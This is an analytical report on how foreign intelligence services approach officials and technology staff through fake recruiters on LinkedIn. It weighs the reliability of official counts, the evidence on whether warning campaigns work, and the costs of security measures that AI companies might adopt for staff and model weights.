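France is the only country with figures for both an early and a later stage. If "several hundred" means 300, 7.5% of the 4,000 targets were compromised, and if it means 500, 12.5% were. Applying those percentages to Britain's 20,000 to estimate that 1,500 to 2,500 people were compromised would be a mistake, because the press accounts don't define "compromised". The French services may also have found many of the false profiles by investigating people who had already fallen for them, which would make the percentages too high.

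Records from an Australian police investigation are a rare source on the stages in between. Information Age's *Chinese spies use LinkedIn to target Australian officials* (2026) summarises an investigation by the broadcaster ABC into several LinkedIn accounts. Police had examined the accounts in the case of Alexander Csergo, the consultant convicted of reckless foreign interference. The accounts operated between 2016 and 2025 and contacted nearly 60 of their connections. Steven Miles, a former premier of Queensland, was connected to one account but never exchanged messages with it, so he would be included in a count of connections but not in a count of message exchanges.

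An employee of Australia's trade agency turned down the money, saying he had a government job, but offered to introduce the sender to his contacts. He would appear as a refusal in a count of payments, but his introductions might have been more useful to an intelligence service than a report. Some of the people contacted gave the accounts their personal details, or discussed continuing by phone, on WeChat or in person. The article doesn't give a number for each of these groups.

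The article mentions only one conviction, Csergo's, which would be a rate of nearly 2% among about 60 people. But police examined these accounts because of Csergo, so the group was bound to include at least one success. Accounts that failed with everyone are less likely to come to police attention.

In October 2026 MI5 said that more than 100 academics with links to Britain had worked on projects of CGTRI, a body that it said funds research for China's Ministry of State Security. China called the allegation "imaginary and purely fabricated" (Stan, 2026). The figure measures more than contact, because these academics did work for the body. But it concerns research funding rather than false job offers, and working on a project doesn't show that an academic knew who was paying or disclosed anything harmful. Dividing the 100 by MI5's 20,000 would therefore not give a success rate.

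### How better detection raises a count

A security service can count only the approaches it finds. If foreign spies made 1,000 approaches a month in Britain throughout the period, and MI5 noticed 17% of them before April 2021 and 33% afterwards, it would have found about 10,000 in the first five years and another 10,000 in the next 30 months. The monthly figure and the percentages are invented, but they show how the published totals could arise without any increase in spying.

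Some evidence suggests that detection improved. MI5 gave its first figure at the launch of a campaign that asked government staff to report suspicious profiles. Visits to the campaign's website rose by 3,630% from a month earlier, according to the Government Security Profession's *Think before you link to the civil service and beyond* (2021). A year later, the government released an app that helped people identify and report such profiles. However, website visits don't show how many people reported a profile, and nobody has published how many reports MI5 received or confirmed.

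Old approaches can also enter a count long after they happened. An investigator who links a profile to an intelligence service can add everyone the profile has contacted to the total at once. If the profile has been active since 2016, this year's total jumps because of messages up to ten years old. A fair measure of growth would use the date of each approach, which the published figures don't include.

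The BfV and MI5 both thought their totals were too low, and they had probably missed some approaches, especially by careful operators. The China Project's *TikTok is the focus of U.S. lawmakers* cites a collection of 595 known Chinese espionage cases compiled by Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA officer. In 218 of them, the spies used no tradecraft, the techniques for avoiding discovery. Some Chinese spies may be careless, as Eftimiades thinks, but careless spies are also easier to catch, so any collection of known cases will overrepresent them.

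Official counts could miss some real approaches and still include false ones. In a University of Portsmouth survey of 1,000 British professionals, which the government cited in its 2022 announcement, three quarters said they had knowingly received requests from suspicious profiles. Most of these profiles must belong to fraudsters, salespeople and others with no link to a foreign state, so an agency that relies on public reports has to separate a few spies from many other fakes. Neither the BfV nor MI5 appears to have published its criteria for doing this.

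Recruiters' increasing use of job adverts may have the opposite effect on future counts. A thousand people could answer a fake advert without the recruiter approaching any of them individually, so a count of messages from malicious profiles could fall while the number of people in contact with a foreign service rises.

### What the totals can support

The totals are good evidence that false profiles linked to foreign intelligence services have contacted thousands of people in each of these countries. The three countries' services may have shared information, so their findings may not be fully independent. But even if half the German and British cases were errors, thousands would remain. Germany and France attributed the approaches to China, as Britain did in 2023. Meyer reports that China's foreign ministry strongly denied the German accusations. The agencies have not released enough evidence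 for outsiders to check most of the profiles.

These approaches are rare compared with ordinary contact between strangers. The Portsmouth researchers estimated that 16.8 million LinkedIn users in Britain may have accepted unknown contacts, about 840 times MI5's later total of 20,000 people approached. But an intelligence service needs few successes. If one in 1,000 of those 20,000 people became a useful source, China would have gained 20 sources, and Eftimiades argues that a single spy can cripple an intelligence agency.

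The figures can't show whether approaches are becoming more common or which country receives the most. Britain's total is five times France's, but the French report may cover a shorter period, or the French services may have searched less thoroughly for approaches.

The official counts are even less useful for estimating the risk to engineers. Only the French count has a published breakdown by employer, and it puts about 2,300 of the 4,000 targets outside national institutions without showing how many worked in technology. McCallum told people in high-tech business and cutting-edge research that foreign spies would be interested in them, but he didn't say how many of the 10,000 approaches were to people in those fields. An AI company therefore cannot use these totals to estimate how many of its staff a foreign service has contacted.

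## Public warnings and whether they change behaviour

Security agencies often support their warnings with counts of approaches, as MI5 did in April 2021. Whether a warning campaign works depends partly on its purpose.

A warning may help targets recognise an approach before they reply. It may also prompt them to report it, so that an agency can look for the recruiter's other targets. Publicity can make a profile or cover company harder for a foreign service to reuse, and it can send a message to the foreign government. When the FBI and the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center released a film about fake recruiters in 2020, a senior FBI official said he wanted to educate the public and to "send a strong message to hostile intelligence services" (NCSC, 2020).

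When an agency publicly names a recruiter, it warns his targets but also alerts him that he has been noticed. He may then abandon the profile before investigators have found everyone he contacted.

### Think Before You Link

Security and behavioural science specialists at CPNI, now the NPSA, designed Britain's main campaign, Think Before You Link. The government's chief security officer launched it across the civil service in April 2021, but CPNI had already released videos to the public in 2020, Australia had borrowed the slogan that November, and one of the posters has a copyright date of 2018. The campaign therefore has no clear start date for comparing behaviour before and after it.

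The posters and wallet cards in NPSA's briefing pack give the advice in four steps: recognise the profile, realise the potential threat, report it to your security manager, and remove it from your network.

The first step has been worded in two ways. On the poster it is a question, "Recognise the profile?", which seems to mean "Do you know this person?" Anyone can answer that, but the answer is no for nearly every honest recruiter as well as for fake ones. The trade association techUK (2021), which passed the advice on to technology companies, worded the step as recognising "the malicious profile". That is much harder, because people can't reliably pick out an AI-generated face and a cover company can have a working website.

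The second step seems to be aimed at people who think their work is too dull to interest a spy. The third assumes that the target has a security manager, which a civil servant normally does but a freelance developer or an employee of a small startup may not. The techUK version also suggests reporting the profile to the networking site or to CPNI. Reporting before removing makes sense because someone who has already removed the contact may find it harder to show an investigator who it was.

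The campaign's launch reached more than 450,000 civil servants, according to the Government Security Profession. A small set of LinkedIn adverts produced over 85,000 views, and people downloaded the campaign's videos more than 1,100 times on the day after the press coverage. The television quiz *Have I Got News for You* also made fun of the campaign. None of these figures shows that anyone treated later invitations differently.

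In May 2022 the government released a free app to put CPNI's advice on phones and tablets, where people do most of their social networking. According to 3 Sided Cube, which built the app, it has lessons that earn users trophies and a "profile reviewer" that helps them judge whether a profile is malicious. Users can also report suspicious profiles for the NPSA to investigate. The reviewer can only work from what the user can see, so it probably helps more against a crude fake than against a real headhunter with a hidden client.

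The app is still available, but few people seem to install it. Its listing was last updated on Google Play in December 2025 and on Apple's store in January 2026. AppGoblin, a site that tracks apps, estimates about 38,200 installations of the Android version, including 92 in the latest four weeks it covers. Even if each installation were by a different civil servant, that would be only about one in 12 of those the launch reached. There is no comparable estimate for iPhones, but the app has too few ratings on Apple's store for an average to be shown.

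### A film and a one-page notice

In the 30-minute film *The Nevernight Connection* (2020), a former US intelligence official, Daniel Landry, meets his recruiter on "Rav-In", a fictional version of LinkedIn (ClearanceJobs, 2020). His contact asks him to get the latest information from old Navy colleagues for a paper. Landry gives a speech, receives an envelope of $100 bills, and only then sees a headline about another American arrested for helping China. He goes to prison for 20 years. Roll Call reports that the film is based on the case of Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who received the same sentence.

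A story can show how one small favour leads to the next, which is hard to do on a poster. But Landry's sentence is not typical for people who write reports for fake consultancies; the three Americans who wrote for Dickson Yeo apparently faced no charges. A viewer who has already sold one harmless report might conclude from the film that it is too late to tell anyone, although reporting the contact then would probably be the safest choice. Nobody seems to have tested whether the film has this effect.

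The NCSC gave the film to intelligence agencies first and released it publicly a month later to reach companies and universities. Roll Call says the FBI's intended audience included executives at leading technology companies. The film came with advice never to accept an invitation from a stranger, "even if they are a friend of a friend". Anyone who followed this strictly would lose much of the benefit of a networking site. The US government has since archived the NCSC's web page for the film, *Intelligence Threats & Social Media Deception*, and no longer updates it.

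The NCSC's April 2025 notice is more realistic because it allows people to accept a stranger's invitation once they have checked it by other means. The FBI's June 2026 slogan, "Verify before you trust", quoted by ICIJ, also emphasises checking first.

The notice appeared during mass layoffs of federal staff. Nextgov's *China is trying to recruit current and former feds, intelligence document warns* (2025) calls it one of the first public acknowledgements by US intelligence that adversaries were exploiting the layoffs. The notice lists six warning signs, including a disproportionately high salary for remote work and a "limited" opportunity for quick payment. Its example is Thomas Zhao, the sailor whose handler posed as a maritime researcher. Zhao's recruitment began in an online chat group about stock trading, according to The Washington Times (2025), so the six signs, which mostly describe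 job offers, might not have helped him.

Most warnings explain how to spot a fake recruiter, but in this notice the NCSC also tries to address the reasons someone might say yes. It asks employers to answer the concerns of staff "with patience and empathy", plan departures properly, and offer departing employees financial, career and mental health support. It asks serving officials to have a security officer review any outside job. Someone who has just been laid off may no longer have a security officer, but can contact the FBI through the field offices and telephone line listed in the notice.

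### Warnings for high-tech staff

The New Daily (2020) reported that the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) adopted the British slogan for its first public awareness campaign. The campaign was aimed mainly at government and defence staff with clearances. According to ACS, Australia's professional association for technology workers, it asked LinkedIn users to be careful about listing their skills, projects and teams. An official in a secret post can probably leave these out without much harm, but an AI engineer's profile would be almost empty without them, and companies with real jobs to fill would struggle to find her.

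The Dutch campaign of February 2022 was more relevant to engineers. NL Times' *Russia, China spying on Dutch companies via LinkedIn* (2022) reports that the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, had found Chinese and Russian services systematically approaching thousands of employees at high-tech companies. The spies posed as recruiters and also as fellow scientists and technicians, who may arouse less suspicion because researchers often hear from strangers in their field. The AIVD used invented but realistic cases to show the public how an approach develops, according to blog.cyberwar.nl (2022).

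Techzine's *Chinese and Russian spies target Dutch IT professionals via LinkedIn* describes how two Dutch chip companies handled the risk. Both allowed staff to use LinkedIn, but NXP made employees check their posts for legal problems first, while ASML briefed its staff on the dangers. Checking posts limits what a spy can learn from a profile. Employees who have already received a message may get more help from a briefing.

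### Naming two recruiters

The speakers of both houses of Parliament circulated MI5's alert of 18 November 2025 to members and their staff. According to LBC, the alert named Amanda Qiu of BR-YR Executive Search and Shirly Shen of Internship Union, and the Conservative MP Neil O'Brien said both had tried to contact his staff. Names let people search the messages they already have as well as check new ones, while a list of warning signs mostly helps with new ones.

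The UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK* says the two profiles are believed to belong to legitimate headhunters working for Chinese intelligence officers. If so, a target who checked whether the women existed would have been falsely reassured. The alert would also disrupt the Chinese service more than exposing invented recruiters would, because an operator can replace an invented recruiter in minutes, but a real headhunter can't easily change her name and start another career. For the same reason, a mistake by MI5 would seriously harm an innocent person, who would have little chance of seeing the evidence against her.

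The Chinese embassy in London dismissed the allegations as "pure fabrication and malicious slander", Newsday reported. The alert also said that similar profiles were acting as fronts, so someone who finds neither name in their inbox may still have been contacted by one of the others.

The British government describes such alerts as one of the main tools for undermining spies' ability to operate. The Nimbus Hub case suggests that exposure doesn't always have that effect. Ministers may also have had a political reason to publicise the alert. The prosecution of two men accused of spying for China had collapsed two months earlier, and opposition parties were saying the government wasn't doing enough.

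### What the Portsmouth surveys found

The main public evidence on how British professionals respond to strangers online comes from the University of Portsmouth. In April 2022, a month before the app came out, Mark Button and David Shepherd surveyed 1,000 professionals who used LinkedIn or Facebook for professional networking. University of Portsmouth (2022) reports that 51% accepted link requests automatically and 45% believed individuals were rarely targeted. When asked about the motives behind fake profiles, 80% thought of fraud and 64% of economic espionage. More than half (53%) could not name a state that used such profiles.

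The researchers estimated that 16.8 million British LinkedIn users might have accepted unknown contacts, including 1.6 million in sensitive industries. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with the university's later statement that Britain has 12.8 million professionals. The researchers may have applied professionals' answers to LinkedIn users in general, or the two figures may be based on different definitions.

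The second survey, reported in Button, Shepherd and Jung's *Economic espionage via fake social media profiles in the UK* (2025), covered only the first step of recruitment, the link request. Its 2,000 respondents were all UK professionals who used social media for work and belonged to a commercial survey panel. The researchers found that some people linked with everyone, and concluded that a quarter of professionals were ill-prepared because they either did not check requests or accepted them despite risky features.

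In the same study, people who preferred contacts similar to themselves tended to reject profiles with the characteristics of espionage, while people who welcomed social difference were more susceptible. This finding is a poor basis for advice, because researchers learn a great deal from people unlike themselves, and an operator who knows that a target prefers similar people can invent a persona with the same degree and hobbies.

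The University of Portsmouth (2025) press release also reports that more than half of the respondents were not confident they could spot a fake profile, 77% had received requests from strangers, and 22% did not understand what counts as confidential information. It calls fake profiles "a leading cause of security breaches", but a survey about link requests cannot show that.

### Why a survey cannot show that a campaign worked

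In the first survey, 51% of respondents accepted requests automatically. In the second, the researchers classed a quarter as "ill-prepared", their own category based on several answers. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show whether behaviour improved after the app's release.

Even identical surveys before and after a campaign would not establish whether it changed behaviour. Attitudes could have changed because of news coverage, company training or the respondents' own experience of fraud. People who remember a campaign may also have been more careful to begin with. Surveys record what people say they do, which may not match what they do when they receive a flattering message.

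The case against the campaigns also doesn't account for what would have happened without them. The university cites the one in four professionals who are unprepared as evidence that "self-policing" isn't working well, but without the campaign the share might have been one in three, or still one in four.

Official statistics are also hard to interpret, because reports increase both when people are more alert and when there is more spying. Prosecutions come too long after the conduct to show whether a warning worked. Nextgov's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) counts at least five cases in which the Justice Department announced charges in 2025 against current or former government personnel accused of passing information to foreign services. Much of that conduct probably took place before the April notice, so the cases don't show that people ignored it.

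### A test that could show an effect

Researchers can get a much better answer by training randomly chosen groups differently, then sending everyone unannounced test messages. Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff did this in *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (2024), with 72 volunteers at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

All the volunteers read slides about security and elicitation. Half of them then received practice messages for about five weeks, with feedback on which ones they should have reported. The researchers then told both groups that the study was over. Over the next 12 months, they sent each person up to 12 suspicious messages, such as invitations to share unpublished work, and five harmless ones.

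| Average response over 12 months | Slides only | Slides and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a suspicious message | 31.0% | 54.7% |
| Reported a harmless message | 8.5% | 18.2% |
| Replied to a suspicious message | 3.9% | 1.3% |

Practice still helped a year later, when 42.9% of the practice group reported the message in the final test, compared with 17.6% of the others. The difference in replies is less certain because so few people in either group replied. The low number of replies also shows that most people who fail to report a message are not about to be recruited. They delete it, which protects them but not the people the recruiter contacts next.

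Practice also produced more false alarms. Suppose that a company's staff receive 1,000 messages from strangers, of which ten are hostile (an invented figure). At the rates in the table, the slides-only group would report about three hostile messages and 84 harmless ones, and the practice group five or six hostile messages and 180 harmless ones. With practice, the company would learn of two or three more real approaches but also receive 96 more false alarms. Caputo and colleagues consider a false alarm the least harmful kind of mistake, which is probably true for MITRE but might not be for a startup with one part-time security manager.

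The study is a limited guide to public campaigns. The participants were volunteers at one organisation that does national security work, and three quarters of them held clearances. The messages came by email and text, not through LinkedIn. Everyone read the slides, so the experiment shows what practice adds to a warning, but not what the warning itself achieves. The practice group also spent more time on the subject, which may explain part of its advantage.

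Still, the slides-only group missed or ignored more than two thirds of the suspicious messages, even though they had read about the warning signs and their employer had a reporting system. That is discouraging for anyone who relies on posters. Caputo and colleagues also cite an earlier MITRE study in which only 35% of employees reported an unambiguous approach by a foreign adversary on LinkedIn.

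A test of Think Before You Link could use the same method. Researchers would randomly choose which departments or companies receive the campaign now and which receive it a year later, assigning whole workplaces because colleagues share advice. Before the campaign and several months afterwards, staff would receive offers from a mock consultancy mixed with ordinary recruitment messages. The researchers would record who accepted, who replied, who agreed to write a report and who told someone, and would stop before anyone disclosed anything. Both groups would receive the same offers, so a change in the number of real spies could not explain a difference between them.

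Such a test would need many more people than MITRE had. Researchers would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 31% to 41% at the usual 5% significance threshold. They would need more if they assigned whole departments to each group instead of individuals. Because the test would deceive staff, it would need ethical approval and their employers' consent. LinkedIn would also have to cooperate, because its rules forbid fake profiles.

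In its briefing pack, NPSA advises organisations to take baseline measurements, examine reporting statistics and hold surveys or focus groups after the campaign. NPSA does not appear to have published any results, although it may have some.

Measuring whether warnings achieve their other aims would take different evidence. LinkedIn could show whether an alert makes these approaches harder to carry out by recording how long similar profiles take to replace the named ones. The effect on a foreign government is harder to observe, because China denies the accusations whether or not it changes its methods.

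### Who should do the checking

Button and colleagues argue that individuals should not carry so much of the burden. They want employers to improve their training, security services to describe the threat more explicitly, and regulation to force social media companies to tackle fake profiles. Button says many platforms "still prioritise user numbers over user safety".

The agencies address individuals partly because only the target sees every part of an approach, especially after the conversation has moved from LinkedIn to a private app or a café. A platform may see nothing wrong with a real headhunter, and an employer may never learn that an engineer has taken on weekend work. When the app came out, MI5's head, Ken McCallum, said it would help people do "their own digital due diligence" before accepting a contact. A warning can also reach someone within days, whereas a new law may take years.

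However, CPNI's own explanation of the threat suggests that relying on individuals is risky. In a passage quoted by Rowe, it says that "no one is immune" because malicious profiles exploit weaknesses that everyone has. If that is right, some people will be deceived however often the agencies warn them, and other checks have to catch what they miss. The British government seems to accept this to some extent, since its November 2025 plan included working with networking sites to make them harder for spies to use.

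When a warning leads someone to refuse an offer, the offer may not have come from a spy. In June 2026 an Indian media professional told TRT World's *The inside 'job'* that an expert network had offered him $300 an hour on LinkedIn for a project on how people perceive brands. He turned it down, perhaps because he had read about similar recruitment schemes, but he acknowledged that the offer could have been legitimate.

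## What AI employers can do, and at what cost to staff

Recruiting an insider becomes more attractive as an organisation gets better at protecting its buildings and computers, according to NPSA's *Insider Risk Guidance*. An AI company can make an approach harder to start, easier to report and less rewarding if it succeeds, though it can't stop strangers from writing to its staff. There is little public evidence on how well most of these measures work.

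| Stage | Main protection | Public evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before contact | Publish less about projects and access | No known test |
| At contact | Check the recruiter through a separate channel | Such checks have exposed several cover companies, but others would pass |
| During cultivation | Declare outside work and report odd contacts | Practice messages raised reporting in the MITRE trial; no known test of outside-work rules |
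| Coding test | Run it on a separate machine | Follows from how the malware works; no known trial |
| After recruitment | Limit who knows and can copy what | Expert judgement |
| On leaving | Exit briefing and a contact for later reports | No known test |

### Profiles and recruiters

The UK Government advises its staff to consider, before posting anything, whether details such as their department or a sensitive project would help someone hostile. The FBI's version of Think Before You Link puts the most emphasis on hiding a security clearance. Most AI engineers have no clearance, but their access matters in the same way. An engineer who posts "I run the storage for our model weights" shows a fake recruiter whom to approach, whereas "I train language models" reveals little that a published paper doesn't. Engineers can leave out what they have access to and still be easy for real employers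 to find.

The FBI also advises people to accept only contacts they know or whose identity they have verified. An engineer can verify a recruiter by finding his firm's telephone number somewhere other than in his message, calling it and asking whether he works there. She can also look for the firm in the company register of the country where it claims to be based. These checks catch crude fakes but would not have exposed David Zheng's hosts, who used a real university. A LinkedIn badge also proves little about a recruiter's client.

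A company's security team can check approaches from recruiters better than each engineer alone, because it may notice that the same consultancy has written to several employees, but staff have to report the messages first. In *Foreign intel job scams target current, former DOD employees*, Brading quotes an analyst at the US Air Force's investigative service who points out that institutions have no oversight of messages sent to private accounts.

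### Outside work and coding tests

Employers could require staff to declare any paid consulting, including a one-hour call through an expert network, and to say who will receive their answers. If the network won't name its client, staff should refuse questions about their own field. Under such a rule, the fictional infrastructure engineer who wrote a harmless market overview for $600 would have had to mention the consultancy while she still had nothing to hide.

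A complete ban on outside work would be simpler than asking staff to declare it, but it would also stop people from teaching or advising a charity, and anyone who broke it would have a reason to keep quiet. Slow approval has much the same effect. A company that wants honest declarations should probably answer within a day or two and refuse only work that overlaps with its secrets.

Coding tests need a different precaution, because the code can steal an engineer's passwords even if she reveals nothing herself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise keeping unknown code away from any device or file system that holds a company's methods. They warn that flaws in the software used to download a project may let an attacker run code before anyone opens the project, so reading the code first isn't enough. An applicant should download and run the test on a spare computer, or on a rented machine she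 can delete afterwards. Neither should hold company logins, saved browser passwords or cryptocurrency keys.

Employees who are job hunting seldom tell their employer, so a company can't rely on them to ask for a safe machine for dealing with recruiters. It can limit the damage by accepting logins only from computers it manages, which makes a password stolen from someone's home laptop much less useful. However, staff lose the convenience of working on their own devices.

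### Why people keep quiet

The Air Force analyst says one problem is that people ignore suspicious messages and forget them, when even an ignored message could help investigators. "We're not looking to punish someone for being contacted," the analyst adds. But the Five Eyes bulletin of June 2026 mentions prosecutions, lost jobs and lost clearances just before it asks targets to contact their security office. That warning may deter someone who has already sold a report to a fake consultancy from coming forward.

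Fear of blame seems to keep people quiet about other security problems too. According to a figure cited by EMCRC, a British cybersecurity advice centre, 39% of UK office workers would not tell their cyber team about a suspected cyberattack, often because they feared repercussions. An engineer who has taken money from a stranger has more to fear, so security teams may be least likely to hear about the most serious cases.

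NZSIS's *Secure your team*, a guide for New Zealand employers, recommends confidential reporting channels that don't lead to punishment. It also distinguishes people who are tricked into causing harm from those who act for money, out of fear or deliberately. NPSA has published similar principles, according to WaterISAC's *UK National Protective Security Authority* (2026). The distinction is useful in dealing with fake consultancies because someone who is tricked at first can later become a paid source. If her employer would dismiss her at either stage, she has no reason to speak up at the first.

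An AI company could promise not to discipline staff for receiving a message from a fake recruiter, answering it, or writing a harmless report for the recruiter, if they disclose it promptly. It can't promise that the police will ignore a crime, and it should say so, since one broken promise could stop staff from reporting any more approaches. The security team should also agree not to tell managers that someone was looking for another job, so that an engineer can report a fake recruiter without her manager learning that she was thinking of leaving.

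Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says its research found a close link between people's ability to support security and the health of their organisation's culture. This fits the case for no-blame reporting but doesn't prove it, because good management may produce both a good culture and good security. The MITRE trial is better evidence that employers can increase reporting, though it tested practice with feedback, not a promise not to punish staff who report.

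### Limiting what one source can give away

Some approaches will succeed anyway, so a company also needs to limit what any one employee can reveal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how that data affects a secret training recipe. In a company without such limits, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. Under a simple need-to-know rule, the recipe's team sends her only what she needs, a summary of how the results depend on the data.

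Suppose each person who knows the recipe has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of becoming a source in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know it, the chance of at least one source is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If 20 people know it, the chance is about 2%. The reduction would be smaller if a foreign service could find out who the 20 were and concentrate on them.

Model weights are easier to protect because a thief has to copy them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A limit that slowed transfers a hundredfold would make a nine-hour copy take about 37 days, giving the company far longer to notice. Neither measure affects what a researcher can repeat from memory.

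Stricter controls can restrict where staff work, travel and live. At the fourth of the five security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, staff may work remotely only from approved locations, need approval for foreign travel and are searched when they leave secure rooms. At the fifth, which is meant to stop even top-priority state operations, they can't work on the secrets from home and may have to live on site. Dr Chen no longer knows who works on the recipe, and her summary arrives on a storage device under a two-person rule.

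Researchers often need to combine ideas from several teams, so this separation could slow the work it protects. The experts consulted for the study generally agreed that strong controls were useful and costly, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs.

### When people leave

Those experts also thought that even the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with a few days and $1,000, could feasibly obtain secrets through former employees. Former employees may not realise that some of what they know is secret.

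NPSA recommends a formal procedure for every departure, covering building passes, passwords, and the return of files and equipment. It notes that people don't always leave on good terms. The US agency CISA has added advice on contentious departures to its guide, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*.

Staff still remember confidential work after they leave, so the exit briefing should name the subjects that remain confidential and warn that a consultancy may ask about them months later. By then the leaver no longer has a company email account or a security manager. She needs an address or telephone number that works from outside, and the same promise that she won't get into trouble for using it. People who have just been laid off may not feel like helping their former employer, which is a practical reason to treat them decently.

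### Suspicion by birthplace

Xu Yanjun generally chose engineers with connections to China. A security manager might conclude that such employees need closer watching.

Even if family ties do raise the risk, watching employees because they have relatives in a certain country would put many innocent people under suspicion and miss other recruits. Suppose a hypothetical company has 2,000 employees, 400 of them with relatives in that country, and the country's intelligence service recruits one of the 400 and one of the other 1,600. Employees with family ties are then four times as likely to become sources, but watching them means suspecting 399 loyal people and still missing half the sources.

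An intelligence service that knew about the policy could also concentrate on everyone else. The Five Eyes bulletin defines the people at risk by their access and links to government, not by where they were born. The army analyst Korbein Schultz heard from his supposed client soon after gaining a Top Secret clearance. North Korea sends its coding tests to developers worldwide.

There is also evidence of how suspicion affects people. The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to combat economic espionage, and critics accused it of singling out scientists of Chinese origin. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 such scientists at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and many people who think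 about leaving stay. The respondents were also academics who feared federal investigators, not AI staff who feared their employer. But a company that competes for researchers from around the world could still lose some of them if they feel under suspicion.

Suspicion would also damage the company's security by silencing the people who have the most to report if foreign services do approach them more often.

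The usual reply is that employers can base controls on people's access and conduct rather than their origins. Everyone who can access the model weights would need a second person's approval, and investigators would look into undeclared payments or unexplained downloads. NPSA advises employers to decide which roles need online screening and to tell applicants about it early. It also recommends clear policies so that employers conduct security investigations fairly. According to NZSIS, most people who show warning signs never become a threat, and an overreaction can push someone closer to causing harm.

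Even a rule about conduct can fall mainly on one group. The fourth-level controls include monitoring trips to high-risk countries and requiring staff to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. An engineer who visits her parents in China every year will attract attention each time, unlike a colleague whose parents live in Ohio. Staff encouraged to report anything odd may also report an accent or a phone call in another language. An employer can reduce these effects by treating declared family visits as routine and asking people who report a colleague to describe what the colleague did. It can also check whether its investigations of one nationality repeatedly find nothing.

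At the fifth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would restrict some secrets to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. This rule excludes people because of their citizenship, regardless of their conduct. A naturalised citizen could still qualify, so it is not a rule about birthplace. It is meant only for a company's most valuable secrets, and a company that applied it to all its research would lose many of its researchers.

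### Openness and changing jobs

Secrecy also affects people outside the company, because other researchers can't check, correct or build on a method that the company withholds. Controls against spies can also discourage legitimate disclosures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest marking each copy of a secret document so that a leak can be traced to one person, but the same mark could identify an employee who was exposing a safety problem. They include protection for whistleblowers from the second level upwards, and marked copies only at a much higher level.

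Small companies have less capacity for these measures. RAND warns in another report that overly strict government requirements for AI developers could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. A startup can begin with the British government's Secure Innovation guidance, which includes a free personalised action plan.

The best compromise is probably to protect a short list of things strictly and leave the rest fairly open. Model weights belong on the list for as long as the model is valuable. A training method may belong there for only a few months, until competitors discover it or the company stops using it, so each entry should have a review date.

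A short list of confidential methods would also help people change jobs. California, where many AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so companies there rely heavily on confidentiality. If a company tells departing engineers only that "everything" is confidential, cautious ones may avoid using ordinary skills in their next jobs, and others may ignore the exit briefing. If the company instead names six methods and says when it will review each one, engineers know what to keep from a new employer or a stranger offering $300 an hour.
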